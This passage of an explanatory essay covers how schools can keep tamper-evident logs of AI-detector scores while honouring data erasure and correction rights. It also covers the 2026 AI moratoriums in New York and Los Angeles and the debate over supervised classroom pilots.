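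In the European Union and the United Kingdom, people can ask an organisation to erase or correct their personal data. Granting such a request can conflict with keeping a tamper-evident log. If a university deleted a student's entry from the hash chain, every later check would fail, just as it would if someone had deleted the entry to destroy evidence.

A partial remedy is to keep personal details out of the permanent log. The university would store the student's number and score in an ordinary database with a long random string, and the log would contain only a fingerprint of all three. If the student had the data erased, the university would delete the database record, including the random string. The fingerprint would stay in the log, so the chain would still verify, but nobody could recover the score by trying every possible value.

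Even after the details are deleted, the entry's time might identify the student if the submission portal shows that only one person uploaded an essay at that moment. The supplier may also have its own copy. An auditor can't use the fingerprint to recover what was deleted, so the university should log the date of the deletion, the reason and the person responsible. The auditor can then tell a lawful request from a cover-up.

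Corrections are easier because the university can add a new entry instead of changing the old one. The record that the detector gave a score of 0.87 remains accurate even if the student wrote every word. If a panel clears the student, the entry recording that result should appear whenever anyone opens the original.

A student preparing an appeal may need the log long after the university has any use for it. Under European and British law, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to keep it but stop using it for anything else. Organisations can also refuse to erase a record that the law requires them to keep or that they need for a legal claim.

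Contracts can also cause records to be deleted too soon. A Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that suppliers certify that they have deleted student data when a contract ends. This protects most pupils, but a supplier could destroy the only evidence in an open case. The memo would also let districts take their data with them, and a district should take the data for every unresolved case before the supplier deletes anything.

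### Choosing not to use the systems

Some parents and teachers conclude from these difficulties that schools should not give children AI tools at all for now. Without the tools, there would be no chatbot conversations and no need to decide who may read them.

This view prevailed in the two largest American school districts on 2 September 2026. New York's moratorium applies to nearly 600,000 pupils, from the programme for two-year-olds to eighth grade, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on district devices for all students. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved tools after some instruction, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026).

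Parents and teachers had campaigned for both moratoriums. In March, New York had proposed guidelines that would have let individual teachers make most decisions about student use of AI. *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the city dropped the guidelines after protests and that the schools chancellor admitted the draft had "missed the mark". In Los Angeles, members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens came to a meeting to demand a moratorium and had to rewrite their speeches to give thanks instead.

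The campaigners mainly argue that nobody has shown these products to be safe or good for learning, so children who use them are taking part in an experiment. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that one parent spoke of "the guinea pig generation". Better records alone would not answer this objection, since a log can't show whether children learn more with a tool than without it.

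However, a ban is hard to carry out. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says removing AI from school technology is very difficult because suppliers are building it into so many products. Walker gives the example of Google's Gemini, which can appear when a pupil runs an ordinary search on a school laptop. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 but were moving towards allowing it by the following August. Lifting a ban will be harder this time because organised parents are watching.

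A ban on AI doesn't end surveillance either. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that the filter Los Angeles uses to block AI can also record pupils' use of apps "to the second", and that the district plans to share this information with families, teachers and the school board. Students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices without signing in to a district account, and the school then has no record of it.

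These restrictions mostly concern tools that students use themselves. Blocking a student's access to a chatbot does not stop a teacher from running the student's essay through a detector. New York has a separate rule that forbids staff to use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about placement, promotion and graduation. The rule covers most of the uses that can damage a student's record, but parents can't easily check that teachers follow it, because the city would need a complete record of every tool its teachers use, including at home.

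### The case for supervised use

Supporters of supervised use argue that a general ban would also remove useful tools. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology benefits pupils with special needs and those learning English in many ways. New York accepts part of this argument and exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities. Huijts and Suilen consider bans in education neither realistic nor desirable. The Federation of American Scientists would rather set conditions for buying a product than choose between banning AI and leaving it unregulated.

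Up to 50,000 New York City high school students can take part in five pilots in which a trained teacher supervises all use of AI. One product, Edia, coaches students through mathematics problems for no more than 20 minutes a week, and only in class. Julie Samuels, the head of the industry group Tech:NYC, praised the city for listening to all sides but recommended giving high school students more time with tools that prepare them for work.

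The campaigners object that the city has no clear measures for evaluating the tools, Mills Rodrigo reports. New York City Public Schools is still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan", and an advisory coalition is due to make recommendations in April 2027. If more classes apply than the pilots can take, the city could assign places by lottery and compare the results of the classes that got in with those of the classes that didn't.

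The pilots may still give students too little time with Edia to settle whether it works. A student who used it for 20 minutes every week from September to April would have spent about nine hours on it. If the two groups' test scores turned out the same, supporters could say the students needed more time, and opponents could say the tool doesn't work.
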